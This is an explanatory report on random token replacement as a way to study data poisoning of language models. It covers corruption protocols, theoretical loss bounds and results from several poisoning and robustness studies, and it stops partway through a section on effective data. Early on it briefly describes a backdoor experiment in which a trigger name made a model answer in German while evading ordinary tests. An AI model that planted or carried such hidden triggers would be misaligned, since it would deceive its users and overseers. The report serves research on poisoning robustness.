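# Random Token Replacement as Data Poisoning: How Corrupted Training Samples Degrade Generative Models

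## What is random token replacement, and why is it used to study poisoning?

Random token replacement damages a text dataset by a known amount. An experimenter replaces some words in the training text with words drawn at random, trains a language model on the result, and compares it with a model trained on the undamaged text. Researchers do this to find out how much bad data it takes to make a generative model (one that produces text, images or other content) noticeably worse. Most of this work concerns language models and dates from 2025 and 2026.

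### Tokens, loss and held-out text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The list of possible tokens is the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for small experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Training consists of predicting the next token. The model reads the tokens x₁ to xᵢ₋₁, spreads a probability over the whole vocabulary, and incurs a loss that depends on how much of that probability went to the token that really came next:

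ℓᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The average of ℓᵢ over a text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an average loss of 3.0 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that blind guessing over roughly 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of about 50,000, which is 10.8 nats.

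Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, report damage as the relative rise in perplexity, exp(ΔL) − 1, where ΔL is the rise in loss. If a model's loss goes from 3.00 to 3.05 nats, its perplexity rises by 5.1% but its loss rises by only 1.7%, so it matters which percentage is reported.

Experimenters measure the loss on a validation set, which is text held out of training. In this field they also keep that text free of corruption, and the result is called the clean validation loss. No model can predict random tokens, so corrupting the validation set would raise every model's loss, even a perfect model's, and make models harder to compare.

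### What poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately planting harmful samples in a training set to change how the model behaves. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies such attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack lowers the general quality of the model. A backdoor attack leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged and adds a response that appears only when a chosen phrase is present. In an experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model learned to answer in German when the prompt contained the name Michael. With 100,000 clean examples mixed into its training data, it did so for 72% of the prompts with that name and for none of the control prompts, so a test on ordinary text without the name would not detect the behaviour.

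Random replacement resembles an untargeted attack. It has no trigger and no intended behaviour, so the experiment measures lost quality, not how easily someone could plant a backdoor. Degradation and backdoor studies sometimes use similar poisoned data, though. Halder and colleagues build their poisoned sequences as short chats in which the user's message contains one unusual character ten times, as a backdoor attack might, and the reply is either gibberish or French. But they score the model only on clean text, and because they want to see overall degradation, they use more poisoned data than backdoor studies do.

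Label flipping and semantic tampering are subtler ways to do general damage than scattering random words, and closer to what a competent attacker would do. Label flipping gives training examples a wrong label or answer and leaves the input unchanged. For example, a furious film review is marked as positive. Semantic tampering changes what a text says while keeping it fluent, so a cooking page might say that water boils at 60 °C at sea level.

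### Why experimenters use random tokens

Researchers use random token replacement mostly for practical reasons. A random number generator can corrupt a billion tokens with very little computation. The experimenter knows exactly which tokens are wrong, can vary the amount of corruption while holding everything else constant, and never has to write anything harmful. Label flipping doesn't work on ordinary web text, which has no labels. False text has to be written by a person or another model, and someone then has to judge how false it is. Counting altered tokens isn't enough, since a wrong date and a wrong drug dose may each change only one. Storing a large collection of convincing, dangerous falsehoods is also undesirable.

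Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that replacement, unlike insertion and deletion, preserves the text's length and the position of every other token. This is also a technical reason to use it, because the corrupted copy lines up with the clean one token by token. This alignment does not show whether the damage resembles that caused by flipped labels or planted lies.

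Similar noise also gets into training data by accident. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trace gibberish in crawled text to decoding errors (software reading a file in the wrong character encoding), anti-crawling measures and unmaintained websites; some site owners now also feed garbage to crawlers on purpose. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, add hash strings, which are long codes of digits and letters that identify files or software changes. They simulate such noise because collecting enough of it from real web crawls would take too much computation. Random tokens are nearly the same as this kind of garbage.

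### Corrupting one sentence

The sentence "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. The experimenter sets a replacement rate of 25%, which means replacing two tokens. A random draw selects positions 3 and 7, and a second draw, from the whole vocabulary, supplies "copper" and "window".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
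| Before | The | ferry | leaves | the | harbour | at | noon | . |
| After | The | ferry | copper | the | harbour | at | window | . |

At position 3, the model learns to predict "copper" after "The ferry", so the target is wrong even though the context is correct. At positions 4, 5, 6 and 8, the target is correct but the context contains "copper". Position 7 has both a wrong target and a corrupted context. Only the first two predictions are unaffected, so replacing two of the eight tokens affects six of the eight predictions.

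The second draw could return the original token, but with GPT-2's vocabulary the odds are about 1 in 50,000. A random token also rarely makes sense in context. Yuan and colleagues tested 128 positions with a larger version of GPT-2 trained on clean text. Its average loss was 4.0 nats on the original tokens and 17.4 on the random replacements. Guessing uniformly across the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the model typically gave the replacements a much lower probability than chance.

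### How much noise is "10% noise"?

Two papers can both report 10% noise and mean quite different amounts. Three symbols help to keep them apart:

- η, the corrupted share: the fraction of training samples that contain corruption.
- r, the replacement rate: the fraction of tokens replaced inside a corrupted sample.
- ρ, the wrong-token share: the fraction of all training tokens that are wrong.

If all samples have the same length, ρ = η × r. If the corrupted samples are longer or shorter than the rest, the experimenter has to count tokens instead.

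Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, choose a percentage of samples and replace half the tokens in each with random ones. Corrupting 10% of samples this way makes 5% of the dataset's tokens wrong. They give such a dataset a quality score of 0.9, although 95% of its tokens are correct, because the score counts samples rather than tokens. In their heaviest setting, they corrupt half of all samples, which makes 25% of tokens wrong.

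Guo and colleagues replace entire sequences in their main experiments, so r = 1 and corrupting 10% of sequences means corrupting 10% of tokens. Zhang and colleagues set the share of tokens directly. Plotting the three sets of results on one chart without converting them will make the Subramanyam noise look about half as harmful as it is.

One of the Subramanyam protocols, used in a parallel set of English-to-German translation experiments, replaced half the tokens of a chosen sample with padding, the blank filler that evens out the length of sequences. This protocol is better left off that chart because padding removes information without adding anything false.

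### Other choices that change the experiment

Noise can fill whole sequences or be scattered among good words. With scattered noise, the model must constantly predict real words from a damaged context, as in the ferry sentence, which never happens in a sequence of pure gibberish. Guo and colleagues also test two intermediate forms. One overwrites runs of 5 to 20 tokens, and the other shuffles the tokens inside windows of 32, so every word is genuine and only the order is wrong.

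Zhang and colleagues compare overwriting tokens with inserting them. To reach a wrong-token share of ρ in a document of n tokens, they insert nρ/(1 − ρ) random tokens between the existing ones. At 10% noise, a 90-token document gains 10 tokens, whereas overwriting would destroy about 9 of the original 90. Insertion preserves every original token but pushes neighbouring ones apart.

A more basic choice is whether the wrong tokens serve as inputs, as targets, or as both. Yuan and colleagues separate these by writing the training loss with two copies of the text, a context copy c and a target copy y:

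L = Σᵢ −ln p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, the context c and the target y are copies of the same text, so corrupting the dataset changes both. The model learns to predict "copper" after "The ferry", and "copper" then appears in its context when it predicts later tokens. If only y is corrupted, the model still learns to predict "copper", but the context for later tokens contains the original word, "leaves". If only c is corrupted, "copper" appears in the context, but the model is never trained to predict it.

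Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give each input token a fixed chance of being replaced by a random one, but keep the original tokens as labels. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, do the same at a rate of 15%. Both teams add the noise to limit overfitting when a model goes through a small dataset many times, not to simulate an attack. Their results do not carry over directly to a dataset whose labels are also wrong.

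Both teams also redraw the noise at every training step. At a 15% rate, the chance that the same token is overwritten on all of ten passes is 0.15¹⁰, about 6 in a billion, so the original word almost certainly appears at least once. When the noise is stored in the dataset, the original word is gone and every pass repeats the same error. The distinction makes little difference when training uses each text only once.

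Studies also differ in the noise vocabulary, the set of tokens from which replacements are drawn. Drawing uniformly from the full vocabulary is simplest, but real garbage is more repetitive. A hash string, for example, contains only digits and a few letters. Zhang and colleagues therefore vary the noise vocabulary from 200,000 tokens down to five. Ru and colleagues draw from all of GPT-2's vocabulary but make about 100 tokens more frequent than the rest, to imitate the real noise they saw. Yuan and colleagues move further from pure chance in one condition by using a small language model to pick wrong words that fit the preceding text.

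Finally, the experimenter can add noise to the clean data or replace some of the clean data with it. Guo and colleagues keep the size of the training run constant, so at 30% noise the model also loses 30% of the clean text. A higher loss then reflects the missing text as well as the noise. Adding noise without removing clean data avoids this only if the training run gets longer. Halder and colleagues keep all the clean documents and insert poisoned ones, with a budget set as a fraction of the clean tokens (a budget of 10% makes up 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%, of the final dataset). They then train the clean and poisoned models on equal numbers of tokens, so the poisoned model still trains on less clean text. To address this problem, Ru and colleagues also compare models that have had the same amount of training on clean data.

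The main protocols compare as follows.

| Study | Form of the noise | Amount | Inputs or targets | Relation to the clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanyam and colleagues | Half the tokens in chosen samples | 0–50% of samples (ρ = 0–25%) | Both | In its place |
| Ru and colleagues | Whole random sequences, about 100 tokens extra frequent | 1%, 5% and 20% of the data | Both | On top of it |
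| Zhang and colleagues | Scattered tokens from a vocabulary of 5 to 200,000 | 5–70% of tokens | Both | Between its tokens or in their place |
| Guo and colleagues | Whole random sequences; also short runs and shuffled windows | 5–50% | Both | In its place |
| Halder and colleagues | Whole chat-style sequences with random bytes or French | Token budget relative to clean text | Both | On top of it |
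| Yuan and colleagues | Scattered tokens, random or model-chosen | 3% and 10% of tokens | Either or both | In its place |
| Chen and colleagues | Scattered random tokens | 5%, 15% and 30% of input tokens | Inputs only | In its place, new draw at each step |
| Shin and Kim | Scattered random tokens | 15% of input tokens | Inputs only | In its place, new draw at each step |

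## How much should wrong tokens raise the loss in theory?

In theory, how the wrong tokens are distributed matters far more than how many there are. If 20% of all tokens are wrong and are scattered through every document, an ideal model's loss on clean text rises by at most 0.223 nats per token. If the same number of wrong tokens fill a fifth of the documents and the rest are clean, the loss rises by at most about 0.0002 nats per token, roughly a thousandth of the first bound.

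An ideal model here has unlimited data and capacity, and its training ends at the lowest possible loss. No real model is like this, so these limits do not predict what an experiment will find. Any damage beyond them must have another cause, such as the noise displacing clean text. The limit for whole documents comes from published work on Bayesian prediction. The limit for scattered tokens, the combined formula and the worked numbers were derived for this report.

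### What an ideal model learns from noisy data

If "harbour" follows a certain context 30% of the time in the training text, a model minimises its average loss by giving "harbour" a probability of exactly 30% in that context. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that any predictor that differs from the distribution of its training data has a higher expected loss than one that matches it. An ideal model therefore reproduces its training distribution, including the noise, so we can calculate the damage by writing down the noisy distribution and using it to score clean text.

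### Wrong tokens scattered through every sample

Let P(w) be the probability of token w in clean text, given what came before, and let V be the size of the vocabulary. An experimenter replaces each token with probability ρ, drawing the replacement uniformly from the vocabulary. If the context is intact, the best prediction is

Q(w) = (1 − ρ)P(w) + ρ/V

The second term is positive, so Q(w) is at least (1 − ρ)P(w). Taking the negative logarithm gives

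−ln Q(w) ≤ −ln P(w) − ln(1 − ρ)

The loss on a clean token therefore rises by at most −ln(1 − ρ), which is 0.051 nats at 5% noise and 0.223 nats at 20%. Perplexity grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ), an increase of 5.3% at 5% noise and 25% at 20%.

Suppose "harbour" has a 30% chance of following "The ferry leaves the". At 5% noise, the ideal model gives it a probability of 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05/50,257, or 0.285001. Its loss rises by 0.051 nats, from 1.204 to 1.255. The ρ/V term adds about one millionth to the probability, so for ordinary words the actual increase in loss is almost equal to the limit.

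The exception is very improbable tokens, on which the noise-trained model has a lower loss because no probability can fall below ρ/V under the noisy distribution. A token with a true probability of 1 in 100 million has a loss of 18.4 nats under the clean distribution but 13.8 under the noisy one. Such tokens are too rare in clean text to change the average much.

Despite this extra loss, the model's predictions still contain everything it learned about language, because anyone who knows ρ and V can recover the clean distribution exactly, as P = (Q − ρ/V)/(1 − ρ). The loss is higher because the model assigns 5% of its probability to random tokens. This does affect sampled text, where about one token in 20 would be random.

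### Learning from damaged contexts

The analysis so far assumes an intact context, but in ordinary training the context contains wrong tokens too. Validation text is clean but not marked as such, so an ideal model has to allow for the chance that some of the preceding tokens are noise.

Shin and Kim work this out for the simplest case, a source in which each token depends only on the one before it. Let p be the chance that the experimenter replaced the context token, π(c) the frequency of token c in the clean corpus, and q(c) the chance that the noise produces c. The probability that an observed c is genuine is

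α = (1 − p)π(c) / [(1 − p)π(c) + p q(c)]

and the best prediction is αP + (1 − α)π. In other words, the model mixes the right prediction for this context with the general frequencies of words, and leans on the general frequencies more when the context looks suspicious.

With 5% noise and GPT-2's vocabulary, a token that makes up 1% of the corpus has a 0.9999 probability of being genuine. For a token that occurs once in a million, the probability is only 0.49, so an ideal model in this simple setting would discount it by about half. Noise in the context mostly hurts predictions that depend on rare words.

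Noise that is easy to recognise also does less harm. On real corpora, random draws often return tokens that never occur in the text. Shin and Kim report an average discount on clean contexts, 1 − α, of at most 0.06 on these corpora, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 on an artificial source whose noise looks like its data. Even on the artificial source, with abundant data and 15% of inputs replaced, the loss rose by only 0.02 to 0.05 nats, against a theoretical limit of −ln 0.85, or 0.163 nats. The targets were clean, so this rise comes only from the corrupted context.

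Averaged over a document, the limit of 0.051 nats per token from wrong targets already covers the harm from corrupted contexts. A clean document of n tokens has a (1 − ρ)ⁿ chance of having no token replaced, so the noisy training distribution gives it at least (1 − ρ)ⁿ times its true probability. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by n shows that the corruption adds at most −ln(1 − ρ) to the loss per token, which is the same limit.

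Single tokens can still exceed the limit. In an article about a ferry named Xanthippe, the first appearance of the name has a lower loss under the noisy distribution than under the clean one, as very surprising tokens do. The ideal model then treats the name as probable noise and predicts the words that depend on it less well. The higher loss on those words can cancel the earlier reduction, but the average over the whole document can't exceed the limit.

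An experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the view that random noise does most of its harm through the targets. At 10% random replacement, a GPT-2 model with noise only in its context had a lower loss than one with noise only in its targets on 99.6% of 19,531 held-out stretches of text. When the replacements were plausible wrong words from a small language model, the model with noisy targets had the lower loss on 95.1% of the stretches. A plausible wrong word is easier to predict as a target than a random one, and when it appears in the context, the words before it don't show that it is wrong.

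### Corruption confined to some documents

Now suppose that the experimenter corrupts a share η of documents and leaves the others alone. Ru and colleagues write the resulting distribution as a mixture. For a whole document x, with clean distribution P and noise distribution N, it is

M(x) = (1 − η)P(x) + ηN(x)

The noise term can't be negative, so M(x) is at least (1 − η)P(x). A clean document's total loss therefore rises by at most −ln(1 − η), however long the document is. Genewein and colleagues prove the general result that using a mixture in place of one of its components adds at most ln(1/w) to the total loss, where w is that component's weight. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) states the same bound and notes that it does not grow with sequence length.

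At η = 20%, the limit is again 0.223 nats, but it now applies to the whole document. Over 1,024 tokens, that is about 0.0002 nats per token. The table compares the two arrangements when the corrupted documents are fully random, so the wrong-token share ρ equals η.

| Wrong tokens | Scattered: largest rise per token | In whole documents of 1,024 tokens: largest rise per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 nats | 0.00001 nats |
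| 5% | 0.051 nats | 0.00005 nats |
| 20% | 0.223 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| 50% | 0.693 nats | 0.0007 nats |

The difference comes from the number of random choices. Scattered noise can corrupt each token independently, so an ideal model has to allow for corruption at every token, while whole-document corruption is decided only once per document. If training cuts a long document into several windows, the limit applies to each window separately because each starts without context.

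The second limit doesn't depend on whether the corrupted documents contain gibberish, French, fluent falsehoods or anything else. With falsehoods, though, the extra loss would fall on the few words where the true and false versions differ, so the average loss could rise only slightly even if what the model states as fact changed a lot.

### How context identifies a corrupted document

The extra loss stays small because a few tokens are usually enough to show whether a document is clean or corrupted. In Genewein and colleagues' account, each component's weight after some text is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to that text, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. With 20% of documents corrupted, the odds of corruption start at 1 to 4. If the first token has a probability of 0.05 in clean text and 1/50,257 in random text, it is about 2,500 times more likely in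 a clean document. Seeing that token lowers the odds of corruption to about 1 to 10,000, and nearly all of the 0.223 nats of extra loss has occurred by then.

Half-replaced documents, like those of Subramanyam and colleagues, take slightly longer to identify. Each position has a 50% chance of keeping its original token, so an ordinary clean token is about half as likely in such a document as in an untouched one, ignoring the tiny chance that random replacement produced it. Each clean token therefore roughly halves the odds that the document is corrupted.

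| Clean tokens read | Odds of corruption | Probability of corruption | Extra loss on the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 0.105 nats |
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 11% | 0.057 nats |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 0.030 nats |
| 3 | 1 to 32 | 3.0% | 0.015 nats |
| 5 | 1 to 128 | 0.8% | 0.004 nats |
| 10 | 1 to 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.0001 nats |

The extra losses over all tokens again add up to 0.223 nats. A random token is much stronger evidence of corruption than a clean token is against it. Yuan and colleagues' clean model had an average loss of 17.4 nats on random replacements. At that loss, one random token multiplies the odds of corruption by about 360, which cancels the evidence from eight or nine clean tokens.

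At other replacement rates, each clean token multiplies the odds by about 1 − r. When r is only 10%, an ideal model needs about 66 clean tokens to become as certain as it would after 10 tokens at r = 50%. One formula covers all these cases. A clean document of n tokens can come from an untouched sample, or from a chosen sample in which every token happened to survive, so its total loss rises by at most

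−ln[(1 − η) + η(1 − r)ⁿ]

If every sample is corrupted (η = 1), this becomes the limit for scattered noise. If some samples are uncorrupted and the document is long, the second term vanishes, leaving the limit for whole documents.

In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves that a mixture's predictions converge to those of the true source as the text gets longer. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor that ignores earlier tokens can't in general match the mixture, because the mixture's weights depend on all the tokens so far.

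Ru and colleagues go further and assume that clean and random text never overlap, in which case the ideal predictions on clean text would not change. The assumption is not strictly true for uniform noise, which can produce any sentence by chance. It also doesn't help with the first token, when the model has no earlier text to show whether the sample is clean. After a few tokens, though, it is very nearly true.

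### What the bounds leave out

When 5% of the training data was random, the loss of Ru and colleagues' GPT-2 models on clean text rose by about 0.2%, or roughly 0.006 nats. That is over 100 times the ideal limit for whole documents of noise, but far below the limit for scattered noise.

One reason is lost clean data. The bounds compare models that have each learned everything possible from their data, so they don't count the harm from overwriting good text. Subramanyam and colleagues' results suggest that this harm can be much larger than the harm the bounds cover. With half the samples corrupted and an average sample length of about 400 tokens, the ideal limit is 0.0017 nats per token. In their fitted formula for loss, the part that depends on the number of training tokens D is 1,441/D^0.396. Halving a clean dataset of one billion tokens would raise that part by 0.123 nats, and the corrupted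 dataset raised the measured loss by 0.129, so at that scale corrupting the samples did about as much harm as removing them. At ten billion tokens, the formula gives an increase of 0.050 nats for removing half the data, but the measured increase was 0.087, so missing text may not be the whole explanation.

Wrong tokens can also raise the loss because a real model has limited capacity. It uses the same parameters for noise and for language, so fitting one can disturb the other. Halder and colleagues analyse a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters. The clean loss is lowest at the best parameters for clean data, and near that minimum it rises with the square of the distance from it. A small share ε of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, so the clean loss should rise in proportion to ε². Doubling a small share of poison should therefore quadruple the increase,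 although in their own training runs the loss rose with a different power of ε.

Ru and colleagues also try to show that this trade-off is harmless. They assume that a model loses k units of probability on clean tokens for each unit it gains on noise, and prove that a small share of noise does not move the optimum if k is large enough. I don't think this proof explains their result.

By rough arithmetic, k would have to exceed about 2,000 at 5% noise, but the small measured rise in loss corresponds to a k of about 17. A model that recognises noise has a low k because it can fit the noise and still predict clean text almost as well. Recognition therefore explains the small rise better than a severe trade-off between fitting noise and predicting clean text.

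Training can also fail to produce an ideal predictor. According to Genewein and colleagues, some setting of the model's parameters must represent the ideal predictor, and training must find that setting. In their experiments, networks learned to match exact Bayesian predictors on strings of 256 zeros and ones whose statistics changed at hidden points. Language is far more complicated than these strings, though, and a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on them predicted poorly beyond position 256 when tested on strings twice as long. Ru and colleagues found that their model's loss on the random training text fell very slowly, whereas an ideal model would settle on the noise distribution and stay there.

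### When the validation set is corrupted too

All of these limits concern clean validation text. If an experimenter corrupts a dataset first and splits off the validation set afterwards, the noise ends up in both parts, and the measured loss becomes a weighted average:

L(mixed) = (1 − η)L(clean) + ηL(noise)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats on clean text and 5% of the validation documents are fully random. No model can average below ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, on tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257. The measured loss is then at least 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 10.8, or about 3.39. Measured perplexity rises from about 20 to about 30, even though the model may be no worse on clean text.

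The mistake can also reverse a comparison. A model trained only on clean text does worse than chance on noise, and Yuan and colleagues measured a loss of 13.6 nats on random stretches of 32 tokens. If the same figure held for whole documents, a clean-trained model would have a loss of 3.53 on the mixed validation set, while a noise-trained model with the same clean loss would have 3.39, so the experimenter would conclude that poisoning had improved the model.

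Scattered noise inflates the average loss even more. When 5% of tokens are random, an ideal noise-trained model has a loss of about 13.8 nats on each random token, because it can't tell which positions will be random. The average over all tokens is about 3.59 nats, not counting any added loss from damaged contexts.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by splitting off the validation set before corrupting any data. If the data is already corrupted and they know which documents are affected, they can report the loss on those documents separately. The training loss of a poisoned run has the same flaw as the loss on a mixed validation set, so comparing it with the training loss of a clean run is a poor measure of the damage.

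## How much does validation loss rise in experiments?

In most experiments, random tokens that make up 5% of the training data raise the clean validation loss by a few hundredths of a nat at most. Ru and colleagues found a rise of about 0.2%, or roughly 0.006 nats, in a small GPT-2 model. At the same share, Subramanyam and colleagues found a rise of 0.017 nats in a model trained on one billion tokens. Some of this rise comes from the noise and some from the loss of the clean text it displaced. In the one experiment where the two effects can be separated, the displaced text accounts for most of the rise.

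### Random sequences added to web text

Ru and colleagues trained five 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages linked from Reddit. One model trained on clean text only. Three trained on text with random sequences added, in amounts of 1%, 5% and 20%, and the fifth trained on text with noise from a different distribution. Each run lasted 300,000 iterations and took about 70 hours on eight graphics cards.

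At 655,360 tokens per iteration, each model trained on about 197 billion tokens. OpenWebText has only about 10 billion, so the clean model trained on every page about 20 times. Spending 5% of training on noise removes one of those 20 passes, and spending 20% removes four. Neither is a great loss when the text is repeated so many times.

The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% at 5% noise and about 1% (roughly 0.03 nats) at 20%. Each setting was run only once, so some of the smaller difference could be chance. However, when Guo and colleagues trained a similar-sized model on clean data three times, changing only the random seed, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.001 nats. The rise of 0.006 nats at 5% noise is therefore probably real, though the two teams' training setups differ.

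Ru and colleagues repeated the 5% test on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. The noisy model's loss was 0.02 nats higher than the clean model's after 10,000 iterations, 0.03 higher after 50,000 and 0.01 higher after 100,000, when the noisy model was at 2.83 and the clean model at 2.82. The clean model's loss fell by 0.07 nats over the last 50,000 iterations, so by rough interpolation, 5% less training on clean text would raise the loss by about 0.005 nats, half of the final gap. They also tested BERT, an older kind of model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. With 5% noise, its final loss was 2.79 nats instead of 2.76, a rise of about 1%.

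The noise in the fifth GPT-2 model's training data followed a Gaussian distribution over token numbers, with a standard deviation of 500, so nearly all of it came from about 2,000 of the 50,000 tokens. This noise is easier to fit than uniform noise: an ideal model would have a loss of about 7.6 nats on it, compared with 10.8 on uniform noise. The fifth model had a lower loss on clean text than its counterpart trained with near-uniform noise, but its accuracy on classification tasks fell by 1.5%.

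Those tasks included telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Ru and colleagues froze each language model and trained a small classifier on its internal features. The clean model and the models with near-uniform noise differed only slightly, although the team thought the risk serious enough to propose a fine-tuning remedy. On text from Wikipedia and scientific preprints on arXiv, the noisy models even had a lower loss than the clean one. Again, the team ran each setting only once.

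*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2026) also found GPT-2 remarkably resilient to wrong tokens. Zhang and colleagues object that Ru and colleagues tested a narrow kind of noise, drawn from the full vocabulary, and show that other kinds can make training fail altogether.

### What Proposition 1 proves

Ru and colleagues explain the small rise with their Proposition 1, which starts from a model trained only on clean text. Let p_c be the typical probability (the geometric mean) that this model gives to the next token in clean text, and let p_n be the same quantity for noise. The model's loss is then −ln p_c on clean text and −ln p_n on noise.

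Now suppose that the model fits the noise a little better, at some cost to its predictions on clean text. It loses ε of probability on clean tokens and gains ε/k on noise:

clean loss = −ln(p_c − ε)

noise loss = −ln(p_n + ε/k)

The training loss is the average of the two, weighted by 1 − η and η. For a small ε, the change adds (1 − η)ε/p_c to the training loss and removes ηε/(k p_n). It lowers the training loss overall only if

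η > k p_n / (p_c + k p_n)

The first part of the proposition covers noise below this threshold, where the clean-trained model is still the best one for the mixed data, so the noise does no harm. The second part covers noise above the threshold, where the model does best to give up some clean probability. The best amount, found from the derivative in the proof, is ηp_c − (1 − η)k p_n. The third part sets an upper limit on the damage. If η is below one third and k is large enough, giving up three times that amount leaves the training loss higher than it was at the start.

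5% noise was above the threshold, according to the arithmetic in the previous section. The proposition is correct given its premises, but its reassuring first part does not seem to apply to the models in the experiment.

It also assumes that clean and noisy text never overlap, meaning that no pair of context and next token occurs in both. Ru and colleagues use this assumption to show that the training loss is a weighted average of the clean and noise losses, but the result holds without it, because an average over any mixture splits in the same way.

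The assumption matters more for their other conclusion, that noise leaves the ideal predictions on clean text unchanged. That conclusion requires that noisy and clean text never share a context. In the ferry sentence, the pair "The ferry" and "copper" is new, but the context "The ferry" also occurs in clean text, so the wrong word changes the distribution of words that follow that context. Scattered noise does this constantly, so the assumption fits the half-corrupted samples below much worse than it fits whole random sequences.

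They also extend the argument to bilingual models. With k = 1 and losses of 2.9 and 2.8 nats on two languages, they calculate that mixing the two raises a loss by at most about 0.1 nats. But the 2.8 figure is for a model trained only on the other language. A model that had never seen French would predict it much worse than English, so this example is weak support for the argument.

### Half-corrupted samples and a scaling law

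Subramanyam and colleagues varied both the amount of training data and the noise. They trained a small Llama-style model, with about 100 million parameters, on 0.1, 1 or 10 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. They replaced half the tokens with random ones in 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50% of the samples. They ran each combination on three different draws from C4, for a total of 63 runs, and measured the loss on 40,000 held-out samples.

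Each model went through its data once. Within a draw, the smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, so differences between sizes do not come from using unrelated text. Another 63 runs trained an English-to-German translation model on 0.5, 1 or 2 million sentence pairs, using padding instead of random tokens.

To summarise the results, they extended the Chinchilla law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to over 400 language models. Their version is

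L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the share of uncorrupted samples, 1 − η. The first term is the loss due to limited model size, the second is the loss due to limited or corrupted data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. If Q is 1, the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla law.

All the runs for a task used the same model size, so the data can't determine A or α, and the fitted E includes the whole model-size term. For the same reason, the experiments don't test the paper's claim that cleaner data can make up for a smaller model.

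The paper fits the other constants both by least squares and by the Huber method, which gives outlying runs less weight. The last column below is not in the paper but is relevant to the discussion of effective data.

| Task and method | B | β | γ | E | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, Huber | 1,441.5 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 3.439 | 1.01 |
| Language modelling, least squares | 1,428.2 | 0.395 | 0.389 | 3.440 | 0.98 |
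| Translation, Huber | 139.6 | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.067 | 0.69 |
| Translation, least squares | 166.6 | 0.263 | 0.185 | 0.147 | 0.70 |

With the Huber constants and one billion tokens, B/D^β is 0.395 nats. Corrupting 10% of samples multiplies this by 0.9^−0.401, or 1.043, an increase of 0.017 nats. Corrupting half of them multiplies it by 1.320, an increase of 0.126 nats. The next table compares these predictions with the measured rises, averaged over the three runs.

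| Training tokens | 10% of samples: predicted / measured | 25% of samples: predicted / measured | 50% of samples: predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.042 / 0.058 | 0.120 / 0.132 | 0.314 / 0.298 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 / 0.017 | 0.048 / 0.054 | 0.126 / 0.129 |
| 10 billion | 0.007 / 0.009 | 0.019 / 0.035 | 0.051 / 0.087 |

The law predicts the rise in validation loss well at one billion tokens, but at ten billion the measured rise is up to 1.8 times the prediction. According to the law, the rise should shrink by a factor of 2.5 each time the dataset grows tenfold. At 50% corruption, it shrank by a factor of 2.3 over the first tenfold increase and by a factor of only 1.5 over the second. Some of the rise may therefore remain no matter how much data the model is trained on, perhaps because a model this small lacks the capacity to fit both the noise and the language.

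The paper argues against such a persistent effect. It plots the rise in loss against Q^−γ − 1, finds nearly straight lines through zero, and takes this as a sign that the remaining terms do not depend on quality. But the lines go through zero by construction, since the rise at Q = 1 is zero, and a persistent effect of roughly the same shape would also give a straight line. That line would be steeper than the law implies, as it is here. The law implies a slope of 0.16 at ten billion tokens, but the measured rise at 50% corruption gives 0.27.

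The exponent γ also depends on how well training went. In a separate test, Subramanyam and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. γ was about 0.39 at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 0.40 at 0.001, the rate in their main runs, but fell to 0.04 at 0.00001. They attribute the drop to undertraining. It isn't evidence of robustness, because a model that learns little from clean text would not do much worse when trained on corrupted text.

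### What is a corrupted sample worth?

"Effective data" is the amount of clean data that would give the same loss as the corrupted dataset. Subramanyam and colleagues write it as D × g(Q), where g(1) = 1, and derive two theoretical values for g from simpler problems.

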